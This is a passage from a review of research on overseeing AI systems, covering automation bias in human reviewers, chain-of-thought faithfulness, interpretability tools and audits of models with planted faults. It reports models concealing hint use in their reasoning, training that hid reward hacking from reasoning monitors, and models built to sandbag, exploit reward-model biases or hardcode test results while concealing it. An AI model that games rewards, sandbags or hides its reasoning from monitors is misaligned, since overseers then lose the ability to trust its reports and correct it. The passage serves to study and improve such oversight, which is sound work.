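| Explanation and sources | 20.1% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The absolute rates would be higher on ordinary questions.

Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the model, raising the criterion, which measures their bias toward agreeing, from 0.61 to 0.86. Showing sources barely changed the criterion (0.55) but improved d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, by about half a standard deviation. People also caught more errors with sources, but adding an explanation undid most of that gain.

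The participants' ratings suggest why. On a seven-point scale, they gave the justification an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they could not use its apparent quality to spot errors. With sources alone, the averages were 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. Explanations also discouraged further checking. After a wrong answer, 65.3% of people who saw neither an explanation nor sources said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw an explanation.

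When people had sources but no explanation, they opened a source on only 28% of the questions. Some of those who opened one found that it contradicted Theta and reported trusting the source. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a model's own citations may not be.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the answer "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. But the contradictions occurred on just three questions, and the wrong answers to those may have been easier to reject anyway.

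### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether expertise protects doctors from persuasive text, using physicians who had also learned about AI's weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients with the option of consulting GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

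About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not prevent the harm, but Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. The score doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors, because it averages over all six cases and includes physicians who never opened the model and so could not be misled by it.

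In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, when physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time overall. Across all questions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's answer and abandoned 23 right ones.

Sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment reject errors, but physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. The results probably differ because of what the sources contained. Readers can catch an error if they notice that a source contradicts the answer. But a passage that appears to agree with a wrong answer has the same effect as a persuasive explanation, and a link makes it look independent of the model.

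Doctors can also reject a model's written answers when they should accept them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

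Sánchez suggests that a fluent diagnosis is hard to use because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is consistent with people both ignoring correct advice and accepting wrong advice, though no trial has tested the explanation directly.

Later trials have been more favourable to physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and another from 2026 in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither showed that physicians with AI necessarily do better than the AI alone. The paper also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

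In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Overseers may therefore need protection from confident advice from people as well as AI, including a colleague's note that an AI output looks fine.

### Finding the false step

Readers of a written argument can also look for a faulty step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well 50 people do this with reasoning shown in six formats. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, which covered grade-school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers planted one false calculation or premise in some of the texts and asked participants to pick the faulty step, if there was one.

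| Format | Overall favourite | Planted error located | Sound reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, little reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority choice from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

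The format people liked most, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. People's preferences were a poor predictor of what helped them, as with the heatmaps and text in the X-ray experiment.

The differences in false alarms could be due to chance. Each participant checked only one text in each format, and only some of those texts were sound, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between 95.5% and 57.1% of errors located. However, the errors differed between formats, because not every format included planted errors from the factual questions.

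These detection rates are much higher than those in most clinical experiments, and the task explains much of the difference. The texts averaged about four steps, participants knew they were looking for errors, and a careful reader could locate each planted error. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could notice a false number in one by comparing it with the right number in another. An overseer who reads one long text about an unfamiliar subject has none of these advantages.

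Reasoning can be hard to check simply because it is long. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in long reasoning complained that it was repetitive and badly organised. They lost track when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some checked the initial plan, others the main assumptions, and several searched the web or relied on what they already knew. They wanted software that would check each step for them.

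### Does the reasoning show how the model got its answer?

A reader who finds every step of a language model's reasoning sound may still not know why the model answered as it did. The written steps can look like a path through a decision tree. In a hypothetical sepsis case, a model might write, "temperature 39.5, so there is a fever; white cells 15, so the count is high; therefore the risk is high." A decision tree could print the same lines, and they would be its whole calculation, but the language model may have reached its answer in some other way.

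A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from everything before it, including the question and its own earlier steps. If s stands for the steps and x for everything the model received, the answers come about as follows:

decision tree: answer = the output at the end of path s

language model: answer drawn from P(answer | x, s)

The steps can influence the language model's answer, because s is part of the calculation, but x also influences it directly. If a nurse had typed "Dr Lee suspects sepsis" into the record, that remark could decide the answer even though the reasoning cites only temperature and white cells. In the extreme case, the steps make no difference to the answer, and P(answer | x, s) is the same whatever s contains. The steps therefore need to be tested for faithfulness, just as a surrogate tree does.

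Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports such a test on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

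In another test, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Sometimes the reasoning instead argued that the wrong answer was right. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning to reveal the hint would have missed nearly every case in those settings.

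Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Multiple-choice questions may also make reasoning look less informative than it can be, because a model can often choose an option without writing out any steps but may need written steps to do a long calculation.

Researchers also test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by altering it. According to *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), they usually cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert an error, then check whether the answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, they generally call the reasoning unfaithful. But the model may have corrected the inserted error, which would mean it was using the reasoning.

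A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may have relied on the last line of the reasoning text rather than on the argument. For *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers kept every correct step and replaced only the final sentence with a wrong answer. Mistral-7B then gave that wrong answer 98% of the time, and the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. Both models are far smaller than frontier models, which may copy the last line less often.

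*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments on grade-school mathematics with models trained on valid solutions. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, so an overseer who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have rejected those correct answers too. According to the paper, these results measure whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful, since a model might do useful work internally and still write a bad derivation.

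A model may not write out all of its reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. The more a model reasons this way, the less an overseer can learn from what it writes, even if what it writes is accurate.

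### When training discourages the mention of shortcuts

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. Taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

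Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes this small run, which was not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the model was behaving better.

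The table applies these figures to a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start, assuming the actual number rose in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Suspicious wording fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model began to mention each shortcut once and briefly instead of discussing it at length. Counting suspicious words would therefore have been badly misleading, but a monitor that reliably detected any mention could still have caught 64% of the shortcuts at the end, down from 89%.

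The mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. This makes it more likely that the penalty, rather than training in general, stopped the mentions. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Models may also differ in how well they can control their stated reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score makes the absence of suspicious remarks weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though it does not show that a model hides anything. To catch the 46 shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out, an overseer would have to examine the solutions or use tools that read the model's internal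 activity.

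## Interpretability tools in the hands of people auditing frontier models

An overseer who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning can try to read its internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into a readable form. Most of these tools explain existing models, as heatmaps and surrogate trees do, but a few research groups train networks that are easier to read from the start.

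### Features and attribution graphs

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. One suspected reason, according to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

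‖h − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × S(a)

Here h is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its strength, and S is a penalty for using many features at once. For example, if the activation is (2, 3, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), strengths of 2 and 3 rebuild the activation exactly.

These features have no names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "legal citations". The label may be wrong even if the feature is real. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of 50 features, in which 38% of the automatically written labels failed. Some were too broad, some were false, and some described the input instead of the feature's effect on the next word. Human experts' labels scored lower than the automatic ones.

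A list of features shows what is active, but not how the model got from the question to the answer. Attribution graphs try to show the steps. Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for part of each layer, built from features, and run it on a single prompt. They then add corrections so that the replacement gives exactly the original output, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones:

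contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

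Attribution graphs are post hoc and, like surrogate trees, explain a replacement that may not match the original model. Without corrections for its errors, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. With them, the outputs always match, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still work differently. When they changed features in the original model to check, the effects generally fit the graph, with some deviations. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

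The 50% figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly, but an auditor mostly wants to understand mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits, which are small parts of a network extracted to explain a task, account for a model's natural errors. Most of the methods preserved the correct behaviour but explained the errors poorly. If a circuit gives the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, it is missing whatever caused the mistake.

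A newer tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description, rewarding descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes include false details. For example, a description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

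### Networks built to be read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could without losing accuracy. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

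One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit counts how deeply brackets are nested. The model averages its bracket signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the asthma rule, people found a general fault by reading how the model worked. But Gao and colleagues had chosen circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

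*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They consider such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match frontier models.

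Concept-based networks give up some of this detail in exchange for size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. The score for each possible next token is then an exact sum:

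score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

In Steerling-8B, an auditor can see which concepts raised a word's score and turn one of them down. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier designs often lost accuracy because their concepts left out information the task needed. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts and remainder reduce that loss, but the auditor cannot read them as easily as the named concepts.

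Only the last step of Steerling-8B is an exact sum. If the model predicts high risk for a patient and "infection" contributed most, the auditor doesn't know why the earlier layers detected an infection. A doctor reading a small decision tree can check the temperature that led to the answer.

### Why a small tree cannot do the job

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models applies to data made up of meaningful measurements. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, and "the 500th token" has no fixed meaning that a rule could use. A decision tree that replaced the model would also need far too many branches. With one leaf for each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, it could predict each token in only one kind of situation. Two preceding tokens alone can occur in ten billion combinations, and frontier models take account of thousands of preceding tokens.

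A decision tree can still replace a language model on a narrow task. A hospital that uses a language model only to sort patients into high and low risk from ten measurements should test whether a small tree is as accurate. For open-ended work such as writing software, overseers have to use post-hoc tools or readable networks that are much less capable.

### Human auditors and planted faults

To test whether these tools expose faults, researchers can train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, it was trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes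 with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it did.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The result is also hard to credit to tools that read the model's activations, because earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In earlier tests with AI auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only if it had been trained on the same data as the model, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search for the documents that revealed the objective.

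Marks and colleagues' audit also included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it could not test whether the teams would have wrongly flagged one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages. Another team of three or four people had to identify which models sandbagged.

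In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. Of the five models, they caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. The probes did better than reading transcripts, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found their results hard to trust.

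In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers and helped the auditors find the one they had missed. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. So the most useful method was to change the model and measure the result, which doesn't explain the model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers, and found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won with them.

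The audit involved only one team and five models, too few to estimate rates reliably. Even three false alarms out of three are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as low as 29%. No team worked without the probes, so the audit also cannot show how much the probes helped.

Other studies with people include a comparison group but do not test whether interpretability tools expose faults. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 people look for failures in generative AI with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the average share of their test prompts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty people did better with the assistant, six did worse, and 35 found no failures either way. The assistant helped in a simpler way, without reading the model's activations.

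*Neural transparency* gave people information from inside a model. In an online study with 80 participants, some designed a chatbot with a display that predicted its traits from its activations, and others worked without the display. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so the display had many errors to correct. People liked it and trusted the system more, but it did not change how they revised their designs. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes another tool for making internal analyses easier to understand, but its developers tested it with users only through subjective ratings. Clinicians' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well they performed, and there is no reason to expect auditors' ratings to be better.

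### AI auditors and planted faults

Most recent tests use AI auditors because human audits are expensive and a person who knows the answer cannot repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

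| Tool given to the AI auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and a method that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool used only the model's inputs and outputs. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

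The tools did help in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools. In another case, the model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features for the formats of programming competitions. The auditor missed their significance and kept asking general questions about puzzles, much as someone reading an X-ray can miss the significance of a highlighted chest tube.

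All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised. An auditor who listed ten suspicions about every model could therefore do well on this test and still be useless to a company deciding which model to release. A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

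Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors the model from Marks and colleagues' audit. Auditors with a new tool that describes activations in sentences found the root cause more often than those without it, even when none could search the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

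*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, is the closest test to the clinical comparison of heatmaps and trees. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, such as a car's price and colour. Each model followed a hidden decision tree with one to four questions on each path. Some models also learned to give their true reasons, and others to give false ones. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly with different kinds of extra information.

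| Extra information | Model not trained to give reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching score how much each fact affected the answer, which makes them similar to saliency maps. They were the only internal tools that reliably helped the auditor. The other tools mostly detected which facts were in the text, whether or not the model used them. Reading the model's stated reasons worked best when those reasons were true, but when they were false, the auditor did slightly worse than with no reasons.

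A simple program did nearly as well as the best internal tool without using the model's activations. It searched for small decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes. For models not trained to give reasons, it predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly. It had an advantage because it was designed on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a tree. When the hidden tree had four questions on each path, every method was right only about 60% of the time.

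*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test of an AI auditor on 32 models trained on real patient data. The auditor saw only the models' predictions and found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. But many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked against the model, and someone would have to investigate those too.

### Faults that nobody planted

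Planted faults may make interpretability tools look better than they are. A model trained on a narrow behaviour often has unusual content in its activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for content that doesn't fit the conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on mistakes that arose naturally.

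Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of experiments testing whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one, a model misread a line of code that produced numbers from 2 to 11, and reported a range of 2 to 9. The line used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers then asked an AI to predict the results of such experiments. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, sentence descriptions of activations, or a model that answers questions about activations.

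None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from all three companies. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The sentence descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. Many heatmaps have the same limitation.

The mistakes were fairly simple, and an overseer could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the finding a bad sign for harder cases, where overseers cannot run such an experiment. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines whether known errors can be corrected. It reports that interpretability methods could not correct a language model's errors in a safety-critical task, even though the model's activations contained almost perfect information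 about the right answer.

Auditors using these tools have had real successes, but it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The sentence descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker, which led the auditors to faulty training data where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues later found that another Claude model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In a blog post on the same work, they note that most case studies in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, do not compare the tools with simply reading the transcript.

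### How to test an auditing tool

The table compares four of these tests on three points that mattered in the clinical experiments.

| Test | Auditors | Compared with no tool | Included sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | People | No | Yes, three of five models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI | Yes | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI | Yes | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | AI | Yes | Yes, changes with little or no effect |

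A fair test of whether a tool helps people would combine all three. For part of this test, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes showing people outputs with errors, asking them to identify the cause with and without an explanation, and measuring their accuracy and time. But if every output contains an error, the test can't measure how often people flag correct outputs as wrong.

Researchers should randomly assign auditors to work with or without the tool. The group without it should have the best simple methods, such as searching the training data and generating many test prompts, because these often did as well as the interpretability tools. Auditors who examine the same model twice will remember what they learned the first time, so each team could examine some models with the tool and others without it. The researchers should confirm that the faulty models misbehave. They should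 not tell the auditors which fault to expect, because people missed planted shortcuts in image classifiers unless they were warned.

They also need to count missed faults and false alarms separately. In this invented example, auditors examine 20 faulty and 20 sound models under each condition.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Sound models flagged (of 20) | 2 | 6 |
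| Correct verdicts (of 40) | 26 | 26 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The tool made the auditors more suspicious of every model and slightly worse at telling faulty models from sound ones. Counting only the faults they found would misleadingly show a 50% improvement.

Such a trial would take a lot of time. To show with 95% confidence that auditors wrongly flag fewer than 5% of sound models, researchers would need them to review 59 sound models without flagging any. In the first phase of the sandbagging audit, people spent an average of 32 hours on each model. At that rate, the sound models alone would take almost 1,900 hours for each condition. AI auditors make large tests practical, but people may use the same tool differently, so a smaller trial with human auditors would still be necessary.

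### When faults are rare

Planted-fault tests usually contain far more faults than ordinary use. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs from a model and 1% are faulty. A tool flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 8 of the 10 faulty outputs and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

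where p is the share of outputs that are faulty, s is the share of faulty outputs the tool flags, and f is the share of sound outputs it flags. The same tool looks very different at other fault rates.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | True flags per 1,000 outputs | False flags per 1,000 outputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
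| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

In a test where half of the outputs are faulty, an overseer would learn to trust the flags. At a fault rate of 1%, the same overseer would find that most flags are false and might start dismissing them, as clinicians do with ward alerts. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the overseer spends about 29 hours to find at most eight of the ten faults, because the other two are never flagged.

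A false-flag rate of 5% is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their sentence descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

If 1% of outputs are faulty, the tool could flag no more than about 0.8% of sound outputs for at least half of its flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, auditors would have to test it on about 370 sound outputs and get no false flags.
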